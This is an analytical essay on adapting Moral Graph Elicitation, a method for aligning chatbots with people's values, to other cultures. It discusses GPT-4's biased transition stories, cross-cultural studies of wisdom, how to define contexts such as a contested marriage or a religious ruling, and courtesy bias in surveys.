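Before writing a story about two values, GPT-4 answered three questions in order:

1. What were both values really about?
2. What has the person now understood about the old value?
3. How does each relevant attentional policy on the old card change?

It turned the answers into a short story in the first person, which participants read next to the two cards.

Klingefjord and colleagues print one example in full, for the context "When motivation is an issue". The old card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The new card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide people towards their passions. GPT-4's output treats both as really about achievement and "personal growth", although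 neither card mentions personal growth. It then states that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline "alone". In the finished story, the narrator sticks to routines until he feels exhausted and uninspired, then chats with a friend about astronomy, spends hours reading about it, and finds that he had "no need for discipline or force". The story leaves out the qualifier "alone" and the idea that discipline might still contribute something.

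The questions push stories in this direction. To say what two values are both about, the model has to find something broad enough to cover them, and growth covers nearly anything. The old value then becomes a means to growth, even if its holder never saw it that way. The next question assumes that the holder had misunderstood something. The last one has the model restate each old policy in terms of the new value, with no step for recording what the person lost. A model trained mostly on English text has also learned from many essays in which someone gives up a rule and discovers what they really love.

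Participants may also answer yes simply because the story's narrator was tired and is now happy. The scenario was about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, while the story is about an adult with a new hobby. A father could be delighted for the adult and still think that a child has to learn to finish boring work.

MGE's definition requires only that the new value clarifies the old one or balances it with others, so it doesn't require a story like this. A person could learn such a value from a teacher, a failure or twenty years of practice. A team can therefore change the prompt without giving up the definition. One example can't show how typical these features were, but the researchers chose this one to illustrate what they mean by a gain in wisdom.

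### The values that won in the United States

Curiosity ranked above discipline in the parenting scenario, and "Informed Autonomy" ranked near the top in the abortion scenario. "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes personal conscience, ranked highest in the part of the graph about religion.

These results may reflect real moral learning. Parents who have tried both drilling and encouragement may know something that stricter parents don't. Women who have faced a decision about abortion may have learned how much it matters to understand the options and not be pressured. Someone who has spent years practising a religion without conviction may have good reasons to think that doing so is hollow. On this reading, voters recognised insights that other people had gained through experience. Most participants (70.3%) agreed that they had learned something about other people's values.

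The other reading is that Americans voted for an American ideal. In all three cases, authority moves from something outside the person (a routine, other people's advice, scripture) to the person's own interest, choice or conscience. This is close to the modern ideal that Charles Taylor describes in his history of the self. GPT-4 identified "personal growth" as the good behind discipline and curiosity, and the phrase also appears in the title of the winning religious card, which was also written by a model. The pattern could be a coincidence, since these are only three values out of 85, and other cards in the same graph involve turning to elders for guidance.

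The evidence that "Informed Autonomy" comes from experience is weaker than it sounds. The value came from only about 13 of the 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion, and those conversations produced 20 different values. Judging by her college story, the Christian participant whose card became "Religious Adherence" seems to have had the same kind of experience, but her value lost. Experienced participants disagreed with one another, and the researchers called their most common value the "expert" value.

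Klingefjord and colleagues also describe one of their survey results in two ways. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% of those with a less wise value endorsed the winner ahead of their own. This is probably the same result, since the appendix refers back to the main text for the figure. The main text's claim is weaker, because people often accept losing a fair vote without thinking the winner was right.

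American data can't distinguish between the two readings because both predict the same votes. Americans will approve the story if they have learned that curiosity really is wiser than discipline, but also if they merely admire people who follow their passions. Checking whether recent immigrants or members of strict religious communities in the United States vote the same way would help a little, although they would still be reading stories from the same model. Votes from Kano wouldn't settle the matter either, since a preference for discipline there could also be a local ideal. But a preference that held in both places, with stories that didn't favour it, would be much harder to dismiss as a local ideal.

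### What people in different countries call wise

The largest recent comparison is *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024). Roughly 2,700 people in 16 samples compared ten characters, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 75-year-old, a 12-year-old and themselves. Each participant compared one character with each of the others on how likely they were to do 19 things when facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. These included thinking logically, caring for others' feelings and paying attention to nature or divinity. Participants then rated how wise each character was.

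The answers fell into two groups in all eight cultural regions. Rudnev and colleagues call them "reflective orientation", which covers thinking before acting, controlling one's emotions and using past experience, and "socio-emotional awareness", which covers care for feelings, attention to other people's perspectives, and humility. Reflective orientation correlated with wisdom ratings at 0.47, and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23. Among characters who seemed equally reflective, those who seemed more socio-emotionally aware were generally rated slightly less wise, except when they all seemed very reflective. Reflective orientation was associated with higher wisdom ratings in every region. The separate effect of socio-emotional awareness was negative in five regions and not reliably different from zero in North America, South America and Morocco.

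This goes against the common idea that Westerners think of wisdom as cool reasoning and everyone else thinks of it as warmth. But the North and South American participants were students, none of the samples was representative, and the study did not include Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates. The researchers chose the 19 characteristics from earlier work on wisdom, and they acknowledge that adding specific behaviours such as praying might have revealed further dimensions. "Wise" may also have meant something close to "knowledgeable" to many participants, since reflection was about as closely related to ratings of knowledge (0.50) as to ratings of wisdom.

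A different approach is to measure how people reason. Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, interviewed randomly recruited people aged 25 to 75, 225 in Michigan and 186 in Tokyo. Participants read newspaper articles about conflicts between groups and letters to an advice columnist about conflicts between siblings, friends or spouses. They said what they thought would happen next and why. Coders who didn't know participants' ages scored the answers on six features: taking others' perspectives, expecting change, seeing several possible outcomes, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise, and predicting a resolution.

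Older Americans scored higher than younger ones. The correlation with age was 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for personal ones, while in Japan both were close to zero. Young and middle-aged Japanese people scored higher than Americans of the same age, but the oldest Americans scored higher than the oldest Japanese on conflicts between groups. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese people learn early to prevent conflicts, while Americans have more of them and keep learning. This explanation is plausible, but the study compared people of different ages at one time, so the American pattern could be a difference between generations. A later review, also called *Aging and wisdom* (2015), cites another study that found no age difference in how wisely American adults reason about personal conflicts.

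The six features are themselves a theory of wisdom. Americans of all ages predicted a resolution to personal conflicts more often than Japanese people did, and Grossmann and colleagues doubt that an explicit focus on resolving conflict is a universal part of wisdom. If that feature alone had defined wisdom, the Americans would have scored as wiser at every age. Scores on different stories were weakly related, with correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18, so a person who reasoned wisely about one conflict often didn't reason wisely about another. This fits MGE's decision to compare values one context at a time.

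Later work makes it harder to rank nations by wisdom. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* (Wei and Wang, 2020) studied 487 people from 25 provinces. People from rice-farming areas in the south reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends or at work than people from wheat-farming areas in the north. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026), 230 Chinese and 239 American participants rated how useful various strategies would be in a conflict. The Chinese participants gave higher ratings, but they were on average 14 years younger, and two of the five parts of the scale didn't work in quite the same way in both countries.

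Cheng and colleagues were mainly interested in an earlier finding that people reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. This would be a modest point in favour of MGE, which asks about a stranger. They expected a smaller gap in China, where a close friend's trouble may feel like one's own. The average gap was smaller there, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with 321 Chinese adults, those who had just recalled an awe-inspiring experience gave slightly higher ratings when thinking about a friend's conflict, 4.16 against 4.02 on a five-point scale. If recalling awe can have this effect, a moving transition story might also affect the judgments that follow it.

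### Shared criteria and different verdicts

People everywhere could agree that a wise person thinks before acting, controls her emotions and learns from experience, and still disagree about almost every arrow in a moral graph. Rudnev and colleagues asked about people and how they think, while participants in MGE judge which of two values should guide a choice.

Two readers who admire reflection and share the same criteria could still judge the astronomy story differently. One could approve of the narrator because he noticed that his routines weren't working and changed his mind. The other could say that he got carried away by excitement after one pleasant conversation, and that a reflective person would have waited to see whether the interest lasted. For the girl considering an abortion, one reader may think that reflecting means finding out what she herself wants, and another that it means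 finding out what God requires.

The research supports the idea that the question makes sense, because people in very different places can compare characters for wisdom and use broadly similar features to do it. This is useful to know before running a study in Kano, but it doesn't predict how anyone there will vote.

### Keeping the old value

MGE treats moral progress as a series of replacements, while some traditions see it as getting better at an existing practice. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that he set his heart on learning at fifteen, and that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds. He practised until he no longer wanted to cross the bounds, and he doesn't describe replacing them with something better. The women in Saba Mahmood's study of the Cairo mosque movement also hoped to become better at a practice they already had.

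If wisdom means fidelity of this kind, the cards at the beginning and end of a transition story would be nearly the same, so there would be no transition to describe. The software might even merge the two cards. A novice and a master could both attend to "what the rite requires", though the novice is anxiously remembering the steps and the master can tell when a grieving guest needs the rite to go more slowly. More detailed cards could record this difference, and the story could then be about someone who moved from the novice's way of keeping the rite to the master's. MGE can handle this case if the interviewer asks for enough detail and the story-writer doesn't assume that the rite must be abandoned.

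Traditions have their own stories of dramatic change, too. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali gave up a prestigious teaching post in Baghdad in 1095 because, he explains in *Deliverance from Error*, he had realized he was teaching for fame and not for God. This closely fits MGE's definition of a gain in wisdom, since he clarified what religious learning was for. But his story ends in stricter devotion, while GPT-4's example ends in freedom from routine. Religious societies often have plenty of transition stories, so a biased template isn't a reason to stop using such stories there.

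The question is harder when a person needs both values. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a duty doesn't disappear when a more urgent one outweighs it. If I stop to help accident victims and break a promise by doing so, I have done the right thing, but I still owe something to the person I let down. On Ross's view, someone who had learned to put emergencies first would still need to care about promises, even in an emergency.

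Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that MGE allows for a third value that balances the other two. For example, someone might learn when honesty should come before tact. Both old cards would then have an arrow to the new one. This works if somebody has written the balancing card. Otherwise, the software can only offer a story in which one value gives way to the other, and a participant who thinks both are needed has to answer "no" or "not sure". Someone who thinks the new value is worse, or who didn't follow the story, could give the same answers.

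### Who is entitled to judge

MGE gives every participant the same vote on what is wiser. Many Muslims think that an ordinary believer should follow a qualified scholar on questions of religious law, and most Twelver Shia choose a living senior jurist to follow. In Ifeanyi Menkiti's account of African thought, elders similarly have greater moral insight. Someone with these views may feel that it isn't her place to say whether "Faith-anchored personal growth" is wiser than obedience to religious law. If she answers anyway, the graph counts her guess as a judgment. If she says she is not sure, the graph doesn't record her view that somebody else should decide.

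Egalitarians reply that a team that gave scholars extra votes would first have to decide which scholars. In Nigeria alone, this would mean taking sides between Sufi and Salafi Muslims, and between Catholics and Pentecostals. Women and young people would have little say in most groups of such scholars, although a chatbot's advice about pregnancy or homework affects them most. Klingefjord and colleagues add that choosing experts in advance keeps a process from recognising new ones.

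Traditions of deference also leave room for individual judgment. A Shia layperson has to decide which jurist to follow. According to a well-known saying attributed to the Prophet, a believer should consult his heart even when others have given him a ruling. If everyone has an equal vote, a person can still defer by voting as her imam would. Letting only imams vote would exclude laypeople who want to judge for themselves.

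That last argument seems right about the vote, so a team should keep one vote per person. It is a weaker defence of the present procedure, because participants see only the story and two cards, and a woman who has never heard her imam discuss the subject can't vote as he would. The team could add an answer such as "I would want to ask someone", followed by a question about whom. Klingefjord and colleagues compare PageRank to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the recommendations. Participants can currently recommend only values, and this answer would let them recommend judges too.

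The team could also ask twenty scholars and elders to vote on the same stories, and publish their results separately beside everyone else's. If the two groups agreed, the dispute about authority would matter little for that study. If ordinary participants preferred conscience to law but also said that scholars should decide, the team would have found a tension in what people think that it could not have seen from either set of votes alone.

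### Telling the story backwards

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a much more capable AI could one day add its own values and arrows to the graph, with people checking its reasoning. Those people would read stories written far better than GPT-4's, so it matters how much the quality of the writing affects their votes.

A simple check is to reverse the story. The same three questions can produce this invented version:

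> I used to follow whatever interested me. I studied the stars in January and took up the guitar in March, and by summer I had given up both. Then I spent a few weeks in my uncle's workshop, where he made me plane the same board until it was flat, long after I was bored. When it was done, I saw that I had never made anything before, and that I needed discipline to finish what I started out of curiosity.

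Both values are still about achievement. The narrator has come to understand that interest fades, and "moments when the user's eyes light up" has become something like "moments when the interest has gone and the work is still there". Many readers who approved of the astronomy story would probably approve of this one too.

Suppose that a team shows the original story to 100 people and the reversed one to another 100, chosen at random, in both Ohio and Kano. The percentages are invented and give the share who say that the narrator became wiser:

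| Story | Ohio | Kano |
|---|---|---|
| From discipline to curiosity | 75% | 70% |
| From curiosity to discipline | 35% | 60% |
| Difference | 40 points | 10 points |

If the team had used only the original story, as in the American trial, it would have found a clear majority for curiosity in both places and reported that they agree. With both versions of the story, the majority rule produces one arrow in Ohio but two opposing arrows in Kano, where each value counts as wiser than the other. The vote in Kano therefore partly measures how convincing a story is.

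Nobody saw both versions, but the figures still reveal something about how many people would approve both. In Kano, the smallest possible share is

$$0.70 + 0.60 - 1 = 0.30$$

and the largest is 60%, the share who approved the less popular version. So between 30% and 60% of people there would say yes whichever way the story ran. The 10-point difference is the only sign of a preference for curiosity, and with 100 people per version the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The team can't tell which value Kano considers wiser, or whether it prefers either. In Ohio the difference is far outside the margin of error.

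A participant in Kano could reasonably approve both versions after careful thought, since a rigid person may become wiser by learning curiosity and a scattered one by learning discipline. The *Analects* has a similar case. Two students ask Confucius whether they should act at once on what they have learned. He tells one to consult his father and elder brothers first, and the other to go ahead. When a third student asks why, Confucius explains that the first is too eager and the second holds back.

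A third version of the story would help to separate careful thought from politeness. The team could write it as warmly as the other two, but have the person move from a value to a reworded copy of the same value. Nobody becomes wiser in this version, so the share of people who say yes roughly shows how many would approve any pleasant story. If that share were 55% in Kano and 20% in Ohio, much of the approval in Kano for the first two versions would probably be courtesy.

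The American trial had at most 15 votes on average for each of its 100 arrows, too few to test every arrow in this way. Testing five pairs in both directions, with 100 people per version, would take 1,000 votes, or about 334 participants reading three stories each. The five should be pairs that affect the winning values, and nobody should see the same pair in both directions.

The control would also help to interpret the American trial, in which disagreement about direction removed very few arrows. Participants had read a story that made the case for one direction, which may explain some of the apparently strong agreement. Nothing in the 2023 report or the 2024 paper suggests that anyone had read the opposite case.

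### Changing the stories and the answers

Stories by local writers could replace some of GPT-4's, and Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give some reason to think this would help. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated every summary into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three readers from a matching country wrote down its moral, which gave 588 morals. Seven language models did the same task after being told to answer as a native speaker from that country. For nearly all the models, the morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

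However, the readers' own cultural differences were small. Two morals for the same story were only slightly more alike when their writers shared a language. The average similarity across languages was 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by 0.011, which was just short of statistical significance. Wu and Piper also had readers make more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. Readers slightly preferred morals from their own culture but consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country.

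The study tested drawing lessons from novels, not writing transition stories, and its models are no longer the newest. Still, it suggests a practical difficulty for a team in Kano. A local writer's story may get fewer approvals than a model's simply because the model writes more smoothly. The team could have the same local editor revise both stories for length and style. It should judge the local stories by whether they contain turning points that the model never writes, such as a rebuke from an aunt or a vow kept for years, rather than by their number of approvals.

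The best local stories may be true ones. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that accounts from participants' own chats could eventually replace generated stories. An interviewer could ask, "Have you ever stopped living by something you once thought important, or gone back to something you had given up?" The team could then count how many people moved from discipline to curiosity and how many moved the other way. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. People who have lived by both values have a similar advantage over those who have only read a story. But these people may flatter themselves, since few like to say that they have become less wise. Asking whether they have gone back to an old value at least avoids suggesting that growth always means giving one up.

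Participants also need a way to say that both values are necessary. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report included an answer for unrelated or parallel values, but closely related values can both be necessary too. If a large share of people chose "a wise person would need both here", the team could link the cards without ranking them, and a chatbot could use both values in that context. The team should decide how large that share must be before collecting votes. Some people will probably choose this answer because it sounds balanced, which is another reason to include the story about a reworded value.

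Finally, the team can ask for a one-line reason after each vote. Suppose 70 people in Kano approve the move from discipline to curiosity. If 40 of them write something like "he is happier now" and 10 write "he listened to his friend", most of the approval has little to do with wisdom in MGE's sense. If instead they write that discipline was always meant to make learning possible, they have understood the question as the researchers intended. Reasons would also help the team interpret rejections. "A child must obey first" and "he will be bored of the stars by next month" both count as a no, but only the first is an objection to the value. The second is a doubt about the narrator, which a better story might resolve.

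## Defining scenarios and contexts for other societies

Many people will explain their votes by saying that the wiser value depends on the situation. A father in Kano might think curiosity wiser than discipline for a daughter who reads without being asked, and discipline wiser for a son who has stopped going to school. MGE can record both judgments, because each arrow in a moral graph applies only in a particular context.

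Klingefjord and colleagues think a divided population can agree largely because many of its disagreements about values come from differences in circumstances, such as being single or having a family of 12. Many conflicts should therefore disappear once people see the contexts in which each value applies. If a conflict remains and no third value balances the other two, the graph yields no recommendation. This happened about 4% of the time in the American trial.

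Contexts also determine which values a chatbot uses. In a demonstration in the 2024 paper, GPT-4 described each stage of a conversation in short phrases, matched these to the contexts in the graph, and followed the values it found there. If a context leaves out something important, the chatbot could follow a value that people chose for a very different case.

Much depends on the contexts, but a language model writes them without participants' help, from scenarios that the researchers picked to be divisive among Americans.

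### Scenarios from one country

A question about the weapons of the January 6 rioters is about domestic politics for Americans, but it is about foreign news for people in Kano or Shanghai, who may not connect it with anything they value. The scenario of a boy who spends all his time at his computer applies only to families that can afford one. A girl considering an abortion would be a familiar case in far more places, although the law may make people afraid to discuss it.

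A team could adapt such scenarios instead of only translating them. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, did this for MCLASH, a set of moral dilemmas for testing language models. They began with 345 situations in English. In one, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 alder trees, and a state ethics commission reprimands their chief for thinking they could keep the wood. A model rewrote the situations for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, replacing American companies and institutions with local ones. Native speakers then corrected the results, using a checklist that included whether the situation could happen in their culture.

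Lee and colleagues dropped situations that were irrelevant or that the model had adapted badly. Of the 345 situations, the Malay version kept 330, the Hindi version 277 and the Chinese version 264. Losing almost a quarter of the situations matters little to a benchmark of this size, but in an MGE study with three scenarios, researchers need to check beforehand that each one makes sense.

Even a good adaptation keeps the original dilemma. Lee and colleagues told the model to preserve the values at stake, so a Korean fire chief still faces the original choice between public ethics and forgiving an honest mistake. This makes sense for a benchmark that compares languages, but it means the Korean set can't include a dilemma that is missing from the English one. They also use language as a stand-in for culture, so one Spanish version has to cover both Spain and Peru.

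The study's findings about culture are less useful for choosing contexts. Lee and colleagues gave small models a list of moral considerations and measured which ones improved their answers in each language. Authority based on relationships helped most in Spanish, which they link to the importance of family in Latin cultures. But a consideration that helps a model reach the expected answer may not be one that Spanish speakers consider relevant. Training in one language also improved performance most in languages with similar grammar or script. Training in Chinese helped little in Korean, and vice versa, despite the Confucian heritage the two cultures share.

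*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), an older test set, was built from local texts. Native or near-native speakers picked 699 statements in five languages from the publications of governments, civil rights groups and news agencies in nine national settings. This avoided translated wording, but the researchers chose the topics, such as immigration and surrogacy. Only 122 statements came from Turkey or Singapore, and none from Africa, Latin America or the Arab world. All five annotators were White and based in the US, the UK or the EU. Official texts also show what organisations demand, which may be very different from the problems people take to a friend or a chatbot.

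### A marriage her parents oppose

Suppose a 24-year-old asks a chatbot whether to accept a marriage proposal from a man her parents oppose. The American trial had contexts such as "When advising someone in distress", so the present method might produce the context "When someone faces a family conflict". The table adds one feature at a time to that context. Its contexts and values are invented.

| Feature added | Context | Values that become relevant |
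|---|---|---|
| None | When someone faces a family conflict | Hearing every side; keeping people on speaking terms |
| Role | When an adult daughter may marry against her parents' wishes | Deciding for herself; honouring the people who raised her |
| Relationship | When she is also close to her parents and usually trusts their judgment | Finding out what they have noticed about him; being honest with them early |
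| Community | When the marriage would also join two families who rely on each other | Finding a relative whom both families respect; leaving room for a later reconciliation |
| Religious law | When she also believes that her marriage needs a guardian | Marrying in a way she considers valid; asking whether her guardian has a proper reason to refuse |
| Consequences for others | When her younger sisters may also find it harder to marry | Protecting people who have no say in her decision |

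The broad context would also cover two brothers quarrelling over land and a wife whose husband hits her. "Keeping people on speaking terms" is good advice for the brothers but could be dangerous for the wife.

Each feature needs careful wording. "When a Muslim woman wants to marry" would be too broad, because schools of Islamic law differ on whether she needs a guardian. Most Muslims in Kano follow the Maliki school, which requires one, though a Maliki judge can overrule a guardian who refuses without good reason. Most in Karachi follow the Hanafi school, which lets an adult woman make her own marriage contract. For a Catholic woman in south-eastern Nigeria, church law bases marriage on the couple's own consent, but custom expects the two families to negotiate.

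The last context in the table is very detailed but omits why the parents object. They may dislike the man's ethnic group, or they may have heard that he beat his former wife. Many people in both Kano and Ohio would probably think their reason matters more than anything in the table, so a team can't rely on its own list of cultural features.

### Roles, authority and the chatbot's own place

Theories of relationships can still suggest what to ask about. The anthropologist Alan Fiske explored his theory among the Moose people of Burkina Faso. Fiske (1992), in *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, proposed that people build their social lives from combinations of four models:

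- communal sharing: treating the members of a group as equivalent
- authority ranking: attending to people's places in a hierarchy
- equality matching: keeping track of imbalances, as when friends take turns to pay
- market pricing: using ratios, such as prices or wages

A daughter's family may share everything and also give her father authority over her. If a groom's relatives offer a bride price, an outsider may see market pricing where the families see a sign of respect.

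The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* explains that each culture has its own rules about which areas of life a model covers, who holds which rank, and how people show rank. In some cultures authority ranking structures marriage, while in others people may consider this immoral. A context should therefore record what the parents' authority covers. The daughter may accept that her father decides where the family lives but deny that he can decide whom she marries.

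Having software assign these labels from a fixed list would be risky. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark for the social intelligence of language models, puts parents and children under communal sharing, and bosses and employees under authority ranking. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives parents' authority over children as an example of authority ranking, especially in more traditional societies. With the benchmark's labels, the context would omit the parental authority that the daughter is asking about. A more useful idea in *SocialArena* is to label whether one side's gain is the other's loss. Her parents may think they would lose a daughter through the marriage, while she thinks everyone would gain.

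*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes relationships by how far people expect them to involve care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. One relationship can involve several of these to different degrees, so this approach describes parents and grown children better than a single label would. The expectations vary between places. For example, neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while those in a city apartment block may owe each other very little. These norms were measured in an American sample, so a study in Kano would have to ask people there what parents may expect of a 24-year-old.

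The same paper applies the model to the chatbot's own relationship with the user. When a lonely person asks for comfort, changing the subject may be appropriate for a maths tutor but badly wrong for a mental health app. Earp and colleagues also point out that the company behind the chatbot is a third party with its own interests, including keeping people engaged. A father in Kano could reasonably object to a Californian company's involvement in his daughter's marriage.

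A context should therefore record each person's role and the authority that comes with it, who else stands to gain or lose, and which rules the user considers binding. It should also record how she is using the chatbot, for example as a search engine, a confidant, or a substitute for an aunt she can't ask.

### Whether the chatbot should answer at all

The question in MGE is what ChatGPT should consider when it responds, which assumes that it should respond. Some Americans would disagree with that assumption. The public exercise that produced "The AI should be fun" included the statement "The AI should not give advice".

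The problem is greater when people think that only a qualified person may answer. If the daughter asks whether her marriage would be valid without her father's consent, she is asking for a religious ruling. Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues (2026) write in *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas* that growing numbers of Muslims ask AI systems such questions. They argue that these systems cannot replace a mufti, a scholar qualified to issue rulings.

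Other Islamic authorities take a similar position. According to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible*, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta ruled against relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran. Its reasons include AI's lack of religious training and scholarly authority, according to ProPakistani's *Fatwa Issued Against Use of AI for Quran Tafseer* (2026). Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* accepts AI as an aid to scholars but not in the role of mufti.

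Some of the objections are about accuracy. Jan's *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) compared ChatGPT's rulings with those of human scholars and found that ChatGPT leaned towards permissiveness and tended to rely on secondary sources. Such a chatbot might tell the daughter that she needs no guardian, and she could enter a marriage that her community, and perhaps she herself, would later consider invalid. A more accurate model might avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't address the scholar Kutty's (2025) objection. Kutty accepts AI as a tool for finding and checking information but argues that authentic Islamic knowledge passes through a chain of reliable scholars going back to the Prophet.

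Some religious institutions are less wary. *Chat GPMufti*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, reports that leading clerics in Iran see AI as a useful complement in issuing rulings, and that a government department in Dubai set up a "Virtual Ifta" programme in 2019. According to CalmFaith, a website about religion and technology, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy decided in May 2025 that developing and using AI is permissible by default. Permission to use AI doesn't give it a mufti's authority, but a team shouldn't assume that Muslim participants will object to religious help from a chatbot. It also can't assume that Christians or Hindus would set the same limits.

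For each scenario, the team can ask participants whether a chatbot should give its own answer, explain what different authorities hold, help the user find a suitable person, or stay out of the matter. Participants may answer differently for different parts of a conversation. Someone who wants an imam to rule on whether a guardian is needed may be happy for a chatbot to help the daughter tell her parents about the proposal. The team should then treat these as separate contexts.

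### Too broad or too narrow

Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of contexts that the votes must cover, so six features produce 2⁶ = 64 contexts. Even if all 1,500 votes that the American participants could cast had been about this one marriage, each context would have received only about 23 on average. That is enough for one or two arrows per context at the American trial's average of 15 votes per arrow, which is already low.

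Narrow contexts can also turn into stereotypes. Suppose a graph contains the context "When advising a Muslim woman from northern Nigeria" and its winning value is obedience to parents. A chatbot might apply that value to anyone who writes in Hausa and mentions a mosque, including a woman who left home at 19 to study and has made her own decisions since. Even if most women in the region agreed with the value, the advice would not suit her.

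A context should therefore name the feature that changes people's judgments rather than a group in which that feature is common. "When the user believes that her marriage needs a guardian" applies equally in Kano, Ohio and Kuala Lumpur. The chatbot can ask the user whether she believes this, whereas a national label makes it more likely to guess. But it can't ask about everything, because someone in distress may give up after a few questions. This is another reason to leave out features that don't change people's judgments.

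National labels can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose the daughter lives in Ohio, and her parents live in Kano and object only to the man's ethnic group. Her friends say she should marry him, and her parents' friends say she should not. The team could file one answer under "in Ohio" and the other under "in Kano", and the graph would show no conflict. But everyone is judging the same marriage, and the woman who has to decide belongs to both places. Contexts can explain disagreements that come from different circumstances, but when people disagree about the same circumstances, the team should leave the question open in the graph.

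### When to split a context

A team could develop its scenarios and contexts in five steps. Nobody has tried this procedure with MGE.

1. Collect situations locally. Ask people of different ages, religions and levels of schooling about the last hard question that somebody brought to them. Radio phone-ins, advice columns and local religious leaders can supply more.
2. Ask what matters before showing anyone a context. A good question is "What would you need to know before you could advise her?"
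3. Write a few broad contexts in participants' own words, and check that people with different views accept the wording.
4. Collect wisdom judgments with a one-line reason for each, and look for a detail that comes up on both sides when votes are divided.
5. Show new participants the same story with that detail changed, and split the context only if their judgments differ and they can say why.

Suppose that 60 people in Kano judge whether a woman became wiser by moving from "Trusting My Parents' Judgment" to "Choosing for Myself", and 36 say yes. The majority rule would create an arrow. But the reasons show that some people imagined prejudiced parents and others imagined parents who knew something bad about the man. The team therefore recruits another 60 people and assigns each of them at random to one of two versions. The results are again invented:

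| Why the parents object | Participants | Say she became wiser |
|---|---|---|
| The man belongs to another ethnic group | 30 | 26 |
| They have heard that he beat his former wife | 30 | 10 |

The difference is 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, which justifies the split. The team adds an arrow towards choosing for oneself in only one of the graph's two contexts, and can test a story that runs the opposite way in the other. The original arrow would have led a chatbot to encourage a woman to ignore a serious warning. The result also has little to do with Nigerian culture, so the team should test the same split in Ohio.

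Smaller differences take many more votes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, the team would need nearly 100 people for each version. It should therefore test only details that many participants mention and that would change the chatbot's advice.

Requiring people to give reasons favours those who are used to explaining themselves. An older woman with little schooling may be certain that the two marriages are different but offer no reason except that anyone can see it. The interviewer could show her both versions and a third that changes something trivial, such as the man's job. If her answer changes only when the reason for the objection does, she has shown what matters to her without having to explain it.

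## Testing the adapted method and combining populations

Suppose a team rewrites the interview, the stories and the contexts, then runs the study with 500 people in Ohio and 500 in Kano. Afterwards, 80% of participants in Ohio and 89% in Kano say they feel well represented. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 13.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the method now works better in Kano, because the whole gap could arise if participants there were more inclined to give a polite answer.

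### Courtesy and habits of answering

Let $s$ be the share of people who really feel represented, and $c$ the share of the others who say yes out of politeness. Then

$$\text{approval} = s + c(1 - s)$$

If $s$ is 60% in both places, approval is 80% where half of the dissatisfied people are polite and 89% where 72.5% of them are. Approval can even be higher where fewer people are satisfied, since it is also 89% where $s$ is 45% and $c$ is 80%. Interviewing more people would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reveal $s$.

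In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strong this kind of bias can be. In Bangalore, an interviewer showed 200 men the same video on two identical phones and told them that one phone used her new video player. 103 men preferred her video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. In a second experiment, one video was visibly worse. Only 4 of 50 rickshaw drivers preferred it when the interviewer claimed neither video, but 27 of 50 did when a foreign interviewer with a translator said it was hers.

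MGE's chatbot writes the card and then asks whether it is accurate, much as the interviewer in Bangalore asked about her own player, though people may be less polite to a chatbot than to a visiting researcher. A team could have a different program ask, and tell participants that this program didn't write the card. The program could also ask when they last acted on a particular line. Dell and colleagues cite a study of patient surveys in Indonesia which suggested that questions about events may be more useful than questions about opinions.

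People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Harzing compared 26 countries and found that Japanese respondents agreed with statements least and chose the middle of the scale most (summarised in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, 2017). People in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle and avoided the ends, while people in Malaysia and India did nearly the opposite. The American trial used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as agreement, so a Japanese participant who likes her card but gives it a 3 would lower the approval rate.

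Changing the question format doesn't stop the habit of agreeing from varying across cultures. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. The habit was strongest in cultures that favour harmony, similarity and receptiveness to influence when people answered ordinary agree-or-disagree statements, but with Schwartz's portraits it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency.

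One remedy is to include some reversed statements, such as "This card leaves out something important to me". A participant who agrees with both this and "This card captures what I care about" may be agreeing out of habit, or may think the card is right but incomplete, so the team should ask which. Statistical corrections are riskier. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) concludes that such habits can have a cultural meaning of their own, so a correction could remove part of a real difference.

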